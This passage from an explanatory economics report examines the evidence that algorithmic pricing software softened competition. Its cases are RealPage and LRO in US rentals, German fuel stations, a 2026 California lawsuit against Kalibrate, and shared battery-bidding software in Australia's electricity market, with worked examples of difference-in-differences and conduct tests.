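If we leave out the third building for now, the regression averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early adopter's rent rises by $20 and the late adopter's stays the same, which gives +$20. From year 2 to year 3, the late adopter starts using the software, and the regression uses the early adopter as its control. The late adopter's rent rises by $10 and the early adopter's by $40, which gives −$30. The estimated effect is the average, −$5, although the software raised the rent in every building that used it.

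The early adopter is a bad control because its rent is still responding to the software. If the software's effect there had stayed at $20, the building's rent would not have changed between years 2 and 3, and the second comparison would have given the correct answer of $10. Adding the building that never adopts helps, but the regression with all three buildings still gives $15, half the true average.

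Calder-Wang and Kim prefer an estimator that the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021. It sorts adopters into cohorts by their year of adoption and estimates a separate effect for each cohort g in each later year t:

effect(g, t) = average change in cohort g from year g − 1 to year t − average change among never-adopters over the same years.

In the example, this gives $20 and $60 for the early adopter and $10 for the late one, all of which are correct. The researcher then averages them in whatever way suits the question. The rent table above shows averages over cohorts within each calendar year, which in the example would be $20 for year 2 and $35 for year 3. Buildings can also serve as controls until they adopt, but not afterward.

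In the rental data, the two methods mostly agree. For 2009, the ordinary regression gives a rent cut of 3.5% and the newer estimator gives 3.7%. Three-quarters of the buildings had not adopted by 2019, so there were plenty of proper controls, and the ordinary regression estimated a separate effect for each year. The methods differ mainly on how long the low rents lasted. The ordinary regression gives significant cuts of 1.5% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011, while the newer estimates for those years are close to zero and not significant.

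The fuel draft uses the two-way regression with an instrument for its main estimates. Some of the increases in margins appeared only about a year after adoption, so stations that adopted early may have been poor controls for those that adopted later. In a simple comparison like the one above, this would make the estimate too low. The problem is limited because about four-fifths of stations never qualified as adopters.

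### What a check of earlier trends can miss

Even when the comparison groups are correct, the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters' and non-adopters' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without adoption. Calder-Wang and Kim checked the years before adoption and found no sign that rents or occupancy were already diverging. This is useful evidence, but the check could have missed a real difference.

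One reason is the low statistical power that Roth and colleagues warn about. If adopters' rents were already growing 0.4 percentage points a year faster than those of non-adopters, the gap would change by 1.2 points over the three years before the baseline year. With a standard error of 0.8 points, a test would fail to detect that change about two times in three. Six years after the baseline, the same trend would have added 2.4 points, almost as much as the estimated effect of the software in 2015 and 2016.

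More data would not remove the bias from a difference between adopters and non-adopters that appears only in a recession. For buildings that adopted in 2008, the years before adoption are 2005 to 2007, when the recession had hardly begun. Across the whole panel, adopters' buildings were about 15 years newer than non-adopters', and 68% of them were in the top quality class, against 35%. Tenants may leave expensive new buildings faster when they lose their jobs, so rents in the two groups could have moved together until 2007 and separated in 2009 even if the software had no effect. Comparing buildings within the same rent range reduces this risk, as does comparing only buildings that adopted at some point, which are more alike. The authors report that their main finding also held in the latter test, with weaker statistical support in the later years.

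Comparing earlier trends also cannot reveal other changes that begin on the date of adoption. A management company might buy pricing software during a wider reorganisation in which it also renovates its buildings. Its rents would have moved in parallel with non-adopters' rents for years before jumping in the year of adoption, just as they would if the software had caused the increase. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that companies usually decide on adoption for their whole portfolio, so events at one building are unlikely to drive the decision. But a company-wide reorganisation would affect the whole portfolio too.

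### When rivals respond

All of these comparisons also assume no interference, and competition makes this hard to satisfy. Suppose that adopters in a town raise their prices by 5. Their rivals don't have the software, but they see that they can charge more without losing customers and raise their own prices by 3. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

5 − 3 = 2.

The adopters' customers pay 5 more and their rivals' customers pay 3 more, but the software's estimated effect on prices is only 2. This is because the design subtracts the rivals' increase as if it would have happened without the software.

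An earlier version of the rental study, Calder-Wang and Kim (2023), in *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices*, gives a formula for the full effect on a market's average price:

market effect = adopters' share × gap between adopters and non-adopters + effect on non-adopters.

If 40% of sellers in the example have adopted, the average rises by 0.4 × 2 + 3 = 3.8. A comparison within the town estimates only the gap of 2, not the 3 that makes up most of the rise.

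The rent gap can even disappear. The 2023 version includes a model in which all apartments are identical and each building has a fixed number of them. When adopters coordinate on a higher rent, non-adopters charge a tiny amount less and fill every apartment. Rents in the two groups are then practically equal, so comparing them would show no effect, even though every tenant pays more because of the coordination. The only detectable difference would be adopters' lower occupancy.

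Responses by rivals can hide benefits in the same way. If non-adopters cut their rents in 2009 because adopters had cut theirs, tenants gained more than the estimated 3.7% suggests. If non-adopters also followed the increases of 2014 to 2016, the estimates for those years understate the effect on adopters' tenants and leave out the effect on other tenants.

The rental study is especially prone to this problem because it compares buildings with others in the same segment, which are their most likely competitors. The fuel regressions compare stations across the whole country and control for how many of a station's competitors have adopted, which should reduce the bias. However, parallel trends are less plausible when the comparison is between distant places. Two expensive apartment buildings in Seattle compete for the same tenants, but they also share a local economy. Rents at a building in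 Cleveland are unlikely to be affected by rents in Seattle, but they may have followed a different path for reasons unrelated to the software.

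## Comparing markets by number of competitors and share of users

Rivals' responses distort comparisons between stations in the same town, but they are reflected in the town's average price, so researchers can capture them by comparing whole markets. This also helps test the claim about why margins are higher, because the possible explanations predict increases in different markets.

Pricing software that raises margins by forecasting demand better or tracking wholesale costs more closely should help a station with no competitors as well as one with several. If the software instead works by softening competition, it can raise margins only at stations that have competitors.

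The number of adopters also helps distinguish better forecasting from coordination. Better forecasting helps each station that buys the software, regardless of what its rival does, so a market where one of two stations has adopted should show about half the increase of a market where both have. Coordination requires both stations, because a station that keeps its price up while its rival undercuts it loses customers.

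Assad and colleagues made both comparisons for German filling stations. The effect sizes differ between versions of their study, and the figures below come from the January 2021 draft unless another version is named.

### Stations with and without a competitor

The draft treats each five-digit postcode as a market. Of the 5,781 postcodes with a filling station, 2,094 have only one, which the draft calls a monopoly, and 1,307 have two. The table gives the estimated effect of adoption in cents per litre, and an asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

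| | Only station in the postcode | At least one other station |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | +0.3 | +0.9* |
| Average pump price | −0.3 | +0.7* |
| Pump price on cheap days (5th percentile) | +0.3 | +1.2* |
| Pump price on expensive days (95th percentile) | −1.2* | +0.2 |

Stations with competitors raised their average margin by about 11%. Monopoly stations showed no significant change in average margin, but their highest prices fell. The paper suggests that the software may have stopped these stations from charging more than was profitable, which would benefit motorists. It may also have helped them vary prices according to who was buying.

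The data on average margins don't rule out that the software had the same effect on monopoly stations as on the others. The monopoly estimate uses 67,300 monthly observations, compared with 380,826 for the other stations, and has a standard error of 0.5 cents. The true effect on monopoly stations could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to +1.3 cents, a range that includes the 0.9 cents estimated for the other stations. The gap between the two estimates is 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.5.

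Monopoly stations may also have gained from better information. On the days when their margins were lowest, adoption added 1.3 cents to those margins, nearly as much as the 1.6 cents it added for stations with competitors. Their pump prices barely changed on low-price days, so the paper suggests that these stations had been poor at following wholesale costs. Softer competition may explain most of the difference in average margins, but the software probably had other effects too.

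Postcodes are also a crude way to define markets. The average station is 1.4 kilometres from its nearest competitor, and 94% of stations have one within five kilometres, so many supposed monopolies must have a competitor just over a postcode boundary. This error should make the two groups look more alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The paper reports that its results also held when a monopoly was defined as a station with no competitor within one kilometre. That definition has the same weakness, since many drivers would go 1.5 kilometres for cheaper petrol.

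### Markets with no, one or two adopters

The comparison of two-station postcodes, or duopolies, is more informative. It takes the average margin and price of the two stations and compares markets where one or both had adopted with markets where neither had. The figures are in cents per litre, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Average margin | Average pump price |
|---|---|---|
| One of two stations adopted | −0.8 (0.8) | −1.6 (1.1) |
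| Both stations adopted | +3.2 (1.2) | +4.0 (1.6) |

Margins did not change significantly when only one station adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38% of the average in markets without adopters, when both did. In a September 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated this increase at 2.2 cents, or 28%. In that draft, they counted a station as an adopter if two of its markers broke within eight weeks of each other, instead of four. In their 2024 article, they added postcodes with three stations and reported that margins rose only if every station adopted, whether the market had two stations or three.

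Much of the evidence against other explanations comes from markets with one adopter. If the software raised a station's margin by 3.2 cents whatever its rival did, one adopter would raise the market average by 1.6 cents. The estimate is −0.8 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.4 to +0.8, which excludes 1.6. Better forecasting therefore cannot easily explain the pattern. The main worry about the brand instrument was that a brand might have told its stations to stop discounting when they adopted the software. That cannot easily explain the pattern either, because such an order should also have raised margins at a lone adopter.

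The average could stay flat even if the adopter's margin rose and its rival's fell. But when examined separately, stations that had not adopted but whose only competitor had showed no significant change in margins or prices.

The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, and only about 100 of the duopolies ever had two adopters. The instrument adds to the uncertainty. For a market with two adopters, it is the product of the two brands' adoption shares at their other stations. If those shares are 30% and 20%, the instrument is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For a market with one adopter, it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. None of the five largest brands passed 40%, so the two-adopter instrument never exceeds 0.16 where two of them compete. The estimate for two adopters therefore depends on small differences in the instrument,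 and a small error could change it a lot.

The duopoly result is also hard to reconcile with the average increase of 0.9 cents for all stations with competitors. About four-fifths of those observations come from postcodes with three or more stations, and few postcodes had more than half of their stations adopt by the end of 2018. If margins rise only when every station adopts, the average increase should have been well below 0.9 cents. One possible reason is again that postcodes don't match markets well. In a postcode with five stations, two at the same junction may compete mainly with each other, and their margins may rise once both adopt, even if the other three don't.

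### The delay and the end of undercutting

The study then examined when margins rose and how the stations' behaviour changed. It measured how often a station cut its price within five minutes of its rival's cut. To measure undercutting, it identified the station in each market that was usually more expensive that month and counted the days on which that station was cheaper. In markets without adopters, this happened on about 10% of days. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

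| Time since both stations had adopted | Average margin (cents per litre) | Chance of following a price cut within five minutes (percentage points) | Days with undercutting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6.2* | −3.1 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +7.9* | −6.3* |
| More than 12 months | +3.9* | +22.7* | −21.3* |

Stations followed their rivals' price cuts more often, without a matching rise in how often they followed price increases. The average gap between the two stations' prices stayed about the same, so both must have raised their prices by similar amounts.

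An invented example shows how matching a rival's price cuts quickly can keep prices high. Two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. One cuts its price by a cent and takes 40 litres an hour from its rival until the rival matches the cut. Both then sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents until prices rise again, four hours after the first cut. The undercutter earns 260 cents an hour more than before until its rival matches the cut, and 100 cents an hour less from then until prices rise. If the rival takes two hours to respond, the undercutter gains €3.20 overall. If the rival responds in five minutes, the undercutter loses about €3.70, and a station that learns this will stop undercutting.

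Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned tacit collusion, which means keeping prices high without an agreement. Their main reason is that margins rose slowly, after a delay. Programs that had failed to learn how to compete would have charged high prices from the start, and margins might then have fallen as the programs improved. The delayed rise fits learning to collude better, and learning programs in simulations also took a long time to settle on high prices.

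The evidence for a delay is fairly weak, though. The standard error on the last margin estimate is 1.8 cents, so the jump from 1.2 to 3.9 could be chance. The data end in December 2018, so the last row includes only markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017. Early adopters may have differed from later ones, so the table may partly compare different markets rather than the same markets over time. The undercutting estimate also cannot be literally correct, because a rate of 10% cannot fall by 21 percentage points, so it is better evidence that undercutting became less common than of the size of the decline.

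### Other explanations for the duopoly results

A simple rule could produce much the same behaviour without any learning. An owner could set the software to match every cut within five minutes and ignore increases. Shell's 2015 price guarantee was a rule of this kind, and the draft cites two studies which found that it quickly raised average petrol prices. Timing counts against this explanation, because a rule works from the day an owner switches it on. But matching did begin to increase within six months, before any clear rise in margins. The programs may have matched cuts from the start, while the stations took longer to discover that undercutting was no longer profitable.

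Little is known about the programs. The fullest published description covers software from a2i, a vendor that denies ever having been active in Germany. The authors think this software seems closer to passive learning, in which a program responds to rivals' past behaviour, than to the experimental learning that has led to high prices in simulations. According to the theory they cite, a passive learner that maximises only its immediate profit cannot arrive at collusion. The stations may have used other software, or the programs may have taken future profits into account, but the draft has no direct evidence of either.

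Another theory is that fast software raises prices without collusion because slower rivals know it will react to their prices. The effect should be largest when only one station has the software, but the draft found no price increase in those markets.

Local conditions are harder to rule out. If a competitor just outside the postcode closes, or a price war ends, margins at both stations will recover, and both owners may have money to spend on software. The market would then have two adopters and rising margins even if the software did nothing. The brand instrument prevents this error only if margins were not already going to rise more in places where two high-adoption brands compete than in other places.

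The fuel results are good evidence that competition weakened where both stations adopted pricing software, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude on their own. The draft also cannot show whether the two stations used the same vendor's software. If they did, the vendor might have aligned their prices.

### Rents, occupancy and penetration

The rental data identify each company's software vendor, so Calder-Wang and Kim could study penetration, the share of a market's apartments whose landlords use the same software. Suppose a landlord raises the rent and loses ten tenants to competing buildings. If 10% of the competing apartments use the same software, about one of those tenants moves to an apartment that uses it. If 50% do, about five tenants move to one. Landlords therefore have more reason to raise rents as penetration grows if they maximise their joint profit, but not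 if they use the software only to serve their own interests.

Rents alone are not enough to tell whether pricing software helps landlords coordinate, because the software may have spread fastest in cities where demand was booming. Occupancy helps separate the two explanations, since a boom fills buildings while coordination leaves more apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents were higher and occupancy was lower where the software was more widely used, which fits coordination but not a simple boom in demand.

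A rise in landlords' costs can produce the same pattern. If repairs and cleaning between tenancies become more expensive, each new letting brings in less profit, so landlords ask for higher rents and accept a few more empty apartments. This applies only to costs that depend on letting the apartment. A property tax due whether or not anyone lives there gives a landlord no reason to leave it empty. Comparing markets within the same year removes the effect of cost increases that hit the whole country equally, but not of those concentrated in the cities where the software was spreading.

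Faster adjustment could also explain the results, since during a recovery it affects rents and occupancy in the same way as coordination. The results on share of users are therefore the strongest evidence of coordination if they also hold outside recoveries.

Studying RealPage's 2017 purchase of LRO, the rent-setting software of its rival Rainmaker, can avoid some of these problems. After the purchase, many landlords who had used competing vendors had the same one, without having made a new decision to adopt. If common ownership of the software led to coordination, rents should then have risen, particularly where both products had many users. Local costs and demand are less of a concern because a national deal between two software companies is unlikely to have depended on the rental market in any one city.

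Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect. This counts against the idea that common ownership alone quickly raises rents. It is weaker evidence about the software's effect through shared data, because the two products' databases may have remained separate after the sale. In that case, a landlord using LRO would have received recommendations based on much the same information as before. The panel also ends in 2019, which leaves only two years for any effect to appear. The test would be more informative if researchers knew when RealPage combined the data, if it ever did, and could look for a change in rents from then on.

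### The Kalibrate lawsuit

Lawyers have since used the German results in a California lawsuit. In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, a complaint dated 22 June 2026, Economides, representing three drivers, accuses the software company Kalibrate and fuel retailers including Marathon, BP, Circle K and Walmart of fixing prices. The drivers allege that the stations give Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales, that its software uses competitors' data to set prices, and that users leave as much as 90% of their pricing decisions to it. They also allege that one feature lets a station start or join a market-wide price increase. The suit relies on California's antitrust law, which has explicitly covered shared pricing algorithms since January 2026.

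Rico (2026) reports in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* that Kalibrate did not respond to a request for comment. The complaint quotes an earlier statement in which the company described its pricing for each customer as "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer", but the plaintiffs argue that Kalibrate's own marketing contradicts this. No court has ruled on the allegations. On 2 December 2026, *Wawa among gas station chains accused of using AI* (Hurley, 2026) reported a new suit that makes similar accusations against several other chains.

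The California plaintiffs put the average overcharge at about 6 cents per gallon, and up to 30 cents where a high proportion of stations use the software. Insurance Journal (2026) reported different maximums, 22 cents for gasoline and 33 cents for diesel. Economides bases the figures of 6 and 30 cents on the study by Assad and colleagues, not on Californian prices.

The plaintiffs equate 30 cents with 4.5% of the pump price, which implies a price of about $6.67 a gallon. At that price, 6 cents is 0.9%. This matches the 2024 article, where a 15% rise in margins would add roughly 1.2 cents to a litre costing €1.36, also 0.9%. The 30 cents is harder to reproduce. In the January 2021 draft, pump prices in duopolies with two adopters rose 4.0 cents from €1.35, or 3.0%, which would be 20 cents a gallon in California. The complaint doesn't include a calculation, and the lawyers may have used a larger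 estimate from the published article.

Even if the German estimate were agreed, the answer for California would depend on what one assumes to be the same in both places. The table applies the draft's results for two adopters in three ways. The margins in the last row are the lowest and highest that the plaintiffs cite for one of Marathon's brands in 2021 and 2022.

| Assumed to be the same as in Germany | Calculation | Increase per gallon |
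|---|---|---|
| Price rise in cents per litre | 4.0 × 3.785 litres | 15 euro cents |
| Price rise as a percentage of the pump price | 3.0% of $6.67 | 20 US cents |
| Margin rise as a percentage of the margin | 38% of 37 to 67 US cents | 14 to 25 US cents |

Scaling by the pump price is the least convincing of these. When crude oil becomes more expensive, the pump price rises, but stations do not necessarily gain more power over their customers. The plaintiffs' figure is high partly because petrol was unusually expensive in June 2026, during the war with Iran.

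A bigger problem is the share of stations that use the software. The largest German effect comes from markets where every station had adopted it. In the Californian areas listed in the complaint, the defendants control between 26% and 41% of stations. German duopolies with one adopter had a higher share, 50%, and showed no increase. The plaintiffs could answer that other stations also use Kalibrate, which keeps most of its customers' names confidential, or that neighbouring stations within these areas have all adopted the software. But they would need to show one of these before applying the 30 cents.

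The software and the setting may also differ between California and Germany. Kalibrate has had contracts with two German brands, but the German study had no data on which program any station used, so its estimates are not specific to Kalibrate. The effect could be smaller in California if stations there see less of each other's prices than German stations do. It could be larger if Californian stations do pool confidential sales data through Kalibrate, since the study had no evidence of such pooling in Germany.

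The evidence from California is thin so far. The plaintiffs say that prices at one Albertsons station rose by 3 to 4 cents a gallon after it began using the software, but this is a before-and-after comparison of a single site. They also point out that margins at the Marathon brand rose from about 37 to as much as 67 cents in 2021 and 2022, more than at other brands. But they say that Marathon had licensed the software since at least 2020, and they attribute the rise partly to a wider decision around 2021 to favour margins over sales volume, a head-office policy whose effect can be mistaken for that of the software.

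If the case reaches discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, Kalibrate's customer records could supply the adoption dates needed for a direct estimate.

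## Testing whether observed decisions fit competition or joint profit

Rents were higher where more landlords used the same software, but comparing markets could not rule out rising costs as the reason. Outsiders rarely know a landlord's costs, so a conduct test infers them from rents. Researchers calculate what costs would have made the observed rents the most profitable choice under competition, do the same for coordination, and check which set of costs is more believable.

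### A two-building example

Suppose two similar apartment buildings each have 90 tenants paying $1,500 a month. If either building raises its rent by $10, it loses three tenants, one of whom moves to the other building. In a real study, researchers must estimate these responses first.

The next step is to find the markup at which neither landlord would want to change the rent. The markup is the rent minus the cost of letting one more apartment, and the answer depends on λ, the weight a landlord puts on the rival's profit. With λ = 0 a landlord maximises its own profit, and with λ = 1 the two maximise their joint profit. Raising the rent by $10 brings in about $900 more from the 90 tenants. The landlord gives up the markup m on the three who leave, but values the one who moves next door at λm. Gain and loss balance when

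900 = 3m − λm, or m = 900 ÷ (3 − λ).

The markup is $300 if λ is 0, $360 if it is 0.5, and $450 if it is 1. A rent of $1,500 therefore fits competition if the cost is $1,200, and coordination if the cost is $1,050. These two buildings alone are not enough to tell which is right.

To separate the two models, the researcher needs an instrument that affects the markup but not the cost. One candidate is how closely a building resembles its competitors, since a landlord's cleaning bill does not depend on what the building next door is like. Suppose a second pair of buildings also has 90 tenants each, and each building loses three tenants if it raises its rent by $10, but the two are so different that no tenant moves between them. Their markup is $300 whatever λ is, and they charge $1,350.

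| | Similar buildings | Dissimilar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rent | $1,500 | $1,350 |
| Cost implied by own profit (λ = 0) | $1,200 | $1,050 |
| Cost implied by joint profit (λ = 1) | $1,050 | $1,050 |

If each landlord maximises its own profit, those with a similar neighbour must have costs $150 higher, for no obvious reason. If they maximise joint profit, there is no such gap, so that assumption fits better. If the second pair had charged $1,500, the assumption that each maximises its own profit would have fitted better, because the implied cost would have been $1,200 for every landlord.

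Real costs also vary for ordinary reasons. The researcher therefore removes the part that a building's characteristics and occupancy explain, and measures how strongly the remainder, called the cost residual, still moves with the instruments:

Q(λ) = (average of ω(λ) × g)²

T = [Q(0) − Q(1)] ÷ standard error.

Here ω(λ) is the cost residual that a given λ implies, and g is the gap between the two models' markups, as predicted from the instruments. Under the correct model, Q should be close to zero. A value of T above 1.96 favours joint profit at the 5% significance level, and a value below −1.96 favours own profit. The test only ranks the two models, and both could be wrong.

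### The test on US apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim ran this test on data from 2009 to 2019 for ten metropolitan areas. They estimated demand from rents, occupancy and census data on which households live in which kinds of housing. On average, a building that raised its rent by 1% lost about 3.3% of its tenants.

They tested users of RealPage's own product and of LRO separately for the years before RealPage bought LRO.

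| Models compared | T | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Own or joint profit among LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.21 | Joint profit |
| Own or joint profit among RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 2.82 | Joint profit |
| Own or joint profit among users of either, 2018–2019 | 1.48 | Not clear |
| Coordination within each product or also across the two, 2009–2017 | 0.46 | Not clear |

The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two results, but these values would not change the conclusion. The unclear result after the purchase is consistent with RealPage's 2024 statement that neither product had access to the other's database.

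Joint profit thus fits better than competition among landlords who use the same software. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, but this does not show that they competed. A test for slight coordination across products, with λ at 0.1, gave a T of 1.92, just short of significance.

The LRO result is also less secure than its test statistic of 2.21 suggests. The standard errors come from only 50 random resamples of the management companies, so they are uncertain by roughly 10%, and a standard error 13% larger would bring the statistic below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Every λ from 0.1 to 1 fitted significantly better than 0, but the test did not distinguish 0.9 from 1 among LRO users. The evidence is therefore stronger that LRO users gave some weight to each other's profits than that they maximized joint profit.

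The instruments measure how similar competing buildings are in age, apartment size and quality. They would give misleading results if similarity and costs rose together. For example, a construction boom may fill a district with similar new towers and also raise local wages for repairs. Costs would then be higher near similar buildings, and the test would wrongly indicate coordination.

### What the $25 a month measures

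For 2019, the markup under joint profit averaged $24.90 a month more than under own profit, or 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. The difference was below $9 in a quarter of submarkets and above $37 in another quarter. The average difference would be $53 if all customers of the merged company maximised their joint profit.

Multiplying $24.90 by the 4.2 million US apartments priced with the software gives $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper puts the annual figure at about $1.5 billion without explaining the difference. Its estimates support the lower figure, since $1.5 billion would require nearly $30 a month per apartment. Even the lower figure applies a markup from ten metropolitan areas in 2019 to a national count from 2023, and assumes that λ is 1. In the two-building example, the markup would rise by $60 if λ were 0.5 and by $150 if it were 1.

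The $25 compares two markups at the rents landlords actually charged, so it is also not a forecast of how far rents would fall if coordination ended. In the example, the markups differ by $150, but if the landlords began to compete, rents would fall by only $90, from $1,500 to $1,410. Rents would fall by less than the difference in markups because lower rents attract more tenants, and a landlord with more tenants gains more from each dollar of rent. The gap between the two amounts depends on the shape of demand and may be small in the actual study, where each building has a tiny share of its market. On the other hand, the $25 leaves out any rent increase at buildings without the software, which is why the authors call their total a likely lower bound.

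### Why the White House estimate is higher

In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost tenants $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million apartments, close to the 4.2 million in the rental study, so nearly all of the difference between the two estimates is in the cost per apartment. Rising rents explain little of that difference, since the estimates also differ as a share of rent.

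The higher figure is not independent evidence of coordination. The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing the rental study, and borrowed its demand estimates from a 2024 draft of the same study. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* starts from two elasticities, the percentage of tenants lost when rent rises by 1%. These are 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. For landlords who share a product, the method draws a straight line between the two. If they have 20% of a city's apartments, their joint elasticity is

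4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.22.

The most profitable markup is the rent divided by the elasticity. At a rent of $1,800, this markup is $427, which leaves a cost of $1,373. A landlord with that cost who maximised only its own profit would charge 1,373 × 4.79 ÷ 3.79 = $1,736, so coordination adds $64 to the rent.

The disagreement widens with updated demand estimates. Using the elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30 from the February 2026 draft of the rental study, the same calculation gives $109.

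The elasticity for all apartments is more likely to be the problem. The 2026 draft also estimates that 79% of tenants who leave a building over its rent move to housing outside the data, such as houses and small blocks. If every building in the data raised its rent by 1%, together they should lose about 0.79 × 3.26 = 2.6% of their tenants. The draft's figure is 1.3%, half as much. These are averages and medians, so they need not match exactly, but the gap is large. With 2.6 in place of 1.30, the calculation gives $34, much closer to $25. If the borrowed figure of 1.93 has the same problem, the $70 is too high.

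The $25 figure does not depend on this shortcut because it comes from estimates of how tenants move between individual buildings. The council had only one average rent for each metropolitan area, and it describes its results as informative about the size of average costs rather than precise. It also notes that the cost should not be attributed to the software if landlords would coordinate without it.

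### Do full buildings leave anything to coordinate?

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords gain little from coordination because their buildings are usually almost full. US apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. In the two-building example, the higher rent increases joint profit only because one of the three tenants who leave moves to the other building. If that building is full, it cannot take the tenant, and there is no reason to coordinate. The article summarises modelling by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol in which coordination raised rents less when buildings were nearly full most of the time.

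This explains a small effect better than it explains no effect. The average building in the rental panel had 194 apartments and was 93% occupied, which leaves about 13 empty. Some of those would be under repair, but a small rent increase nearby sends only a few tenants. The conduct test accounts for capacity by allowing costs to rise as a building fills, but its demand model still lets a full building take more tenants.

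Rents rose by only about 1.5%, while German fuel margins rose by 28% where both of two stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Doane and colleagues use limited capacity to explain the difference, but the first figure is a share of the price and the second is a share of the margin. The fuel increase was only about 1.6% of the pump price, so customers' bills rose by much the same proportion in both markets. There is still a difference to explain when both increases are measured against margins, since the $25 rent increase is roughly 5% of the markup implied by the rental demand estimates.

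The modelling also suggests two ways the software could lower rents. Landlords who see each other's vacancies can cut rents whenever a rival has apartments to fill, which sharpens competition. And a landlord who can forecast demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty while hoping for a better-paying tenant. The forecasting argument implies higher occupancy, but adopters had lower occupancy than other landlords during the recovery, and their occupancy fell further where more of their neighbours used the same software. So far both arguments rest on models rather than rental data. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

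### Shared information or coordination?

Even if λ is 1, the software need not have aimed at joint profit. Suppose it maximises each building's own profit, but learns how tenants respond from months in which both buildings raised their rents by $10. Each building loses three tenants and gains one from the other, a net loss of two. The software then calculates a markup of 900 ÷ 2 = $450, which is the joint-profit markup. Calder-Wang and Kim list mistakes of this kind among the possible causes of their result, along with algorithms that learn to coordinate and instructions written into the software. They had no access to the software and say their findings cannot settle whether anyone broke the law.

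Pooled data could raise rents even if landlords make no mistakes. If the data shows landlords that demand is strong across the city, each can expect competitors to charge more, which makes a higher rent individually profitable. If a conduct test assumes landlords knew less than they did, researchers may wrongly attribute the increase to coordination.

In their January 2026 draft, Calder-Wang and colleagues try to distinguish competition from joint profit maximisation without knowing what information landlords shared. They use Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory that covers every outcome that could arise if each landlord maximised its own profit, whatever information it had. They then calculate the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents without collusion. If every cost in that range is implausible, landlords must have had another reason not to undercut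 each other, such as fear that rivals would retaliate.

The draft places rents within the believable range in a "gray zone", where shared information is enough to explain them but coordination is still possible. Its summary does not estimate how much each contributed. The method also relies on the 2024 demand estimates, so any error in them would affect its results.

### Recomputing the market for Australian batteries

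Electricity markets allow a more direct test, because outsiders can see the bids and know how they set prices. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market between April 2025 and February 2026. These batteries charge when solar power is plentiful and sell in the evening. Owners offer their capacity in up to ten price bands. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet a region's demand and pays every accepted bidder the price of the last offer accepted. Software from an outside provider usually calculates the bids.

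In July 2025 the operator began publishing how much energy batteries had stored. For batteries in the same region, the correlation in the timing of their bid changes then rose from 0.22 to 0.35 if they shared a provider and stayed near 0.04 if they did not. Shared forecasts could cause this pattern even if the software served each owner separately, so the study needed a conduct test to check whether the bids fit joint profit.

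An owner can withhold electricity by pricing it just above the market price. The owner loses sales, but every other seller gets a higher price. Eschenbaum first estimated what each battery's stored energy could earn later in the evening, since an owner may keep it simply because it will earn more then. Eschenbaum then took actual evening bids and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant capacity down to the price band where the market had cleared. An open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program recalculated the price and every battery's profit. With the original bids, the copy's price was typically within 5 cents per megawatt-hour of the real price.

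This yielded 49,481 altered bids, nearly all for selling energy and the rest for services that stabilise the grid. If owners bid as well as they could for a given λ, then on average

change in the owner's profit + λ × change in profit at other owners' batteries with the same software ≤ 0.

Suppose an altered bid would have earned the owner $40 more and cost the others $50. If the owner gives the others' profits no weight (λ = 0), the $40 passed up is unexplained. Any λ of at least 0.8 explains the choice, because the net gain from the altered bid, 40 − 50λ, is then zero or less. The study squares the unexplained gains, adds them up, and picks the λ that makes the total smallest.

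Only two providers, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, served enough competing owners for the test. When either provider had between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price, the best-fitting λ was mostly 1 and never far below 0.75. Below 30%, the best-fitting λ was sometimes also 1, but 1 fitted hardly better than 0, so there was no real evidence of joint profit. Above 70%, a single owner usually held most of the provider's capacity, which left too few cases to test.

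These shares leave out gas and hydroelectric plants, so 30% of nearby battery capacity can be a much smaller share of the whole market. The threshold also comes from only two providers. It still matters to competition authorities, which usually measure concentration by ownership, because 83% of the profit effects on other batteries with the same software fell on batteries belonging to other firms.

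### What else could explain the withheld electricity

Any bid that lowers the price hurts every seller, so λ might reflect a general interest in high prices. An owner with a gas plant, for instance, gains from a high price whoever supplies its battery software. To check this, Eschenbaum replaced the batteries that shared the software with groups of other providers' batteries, matched in number and capacity. For either provider, none of 500 such groupings improved the fit as much as the real one, so the provider seems to matter. However, the better fit could also come from an error that one provider's software makes across all its batteries, such as overvaluing stored energy, because the placebo groups would not reproduce it.

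Hidden costs, such as battery wear, might also explain the bids. The study calculated how large these costs would have to be to fit the bids as well as joint profit does. In most cases they would have to exceed A$11 per megawatt-hour, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy in sensitivity checks. In two cases no finite cost was enough. The evidence for joint profit was weakest for Fluence at shares of 30% to 40%, where a hidden cost of A$8 per megawatt-hour would be enough.

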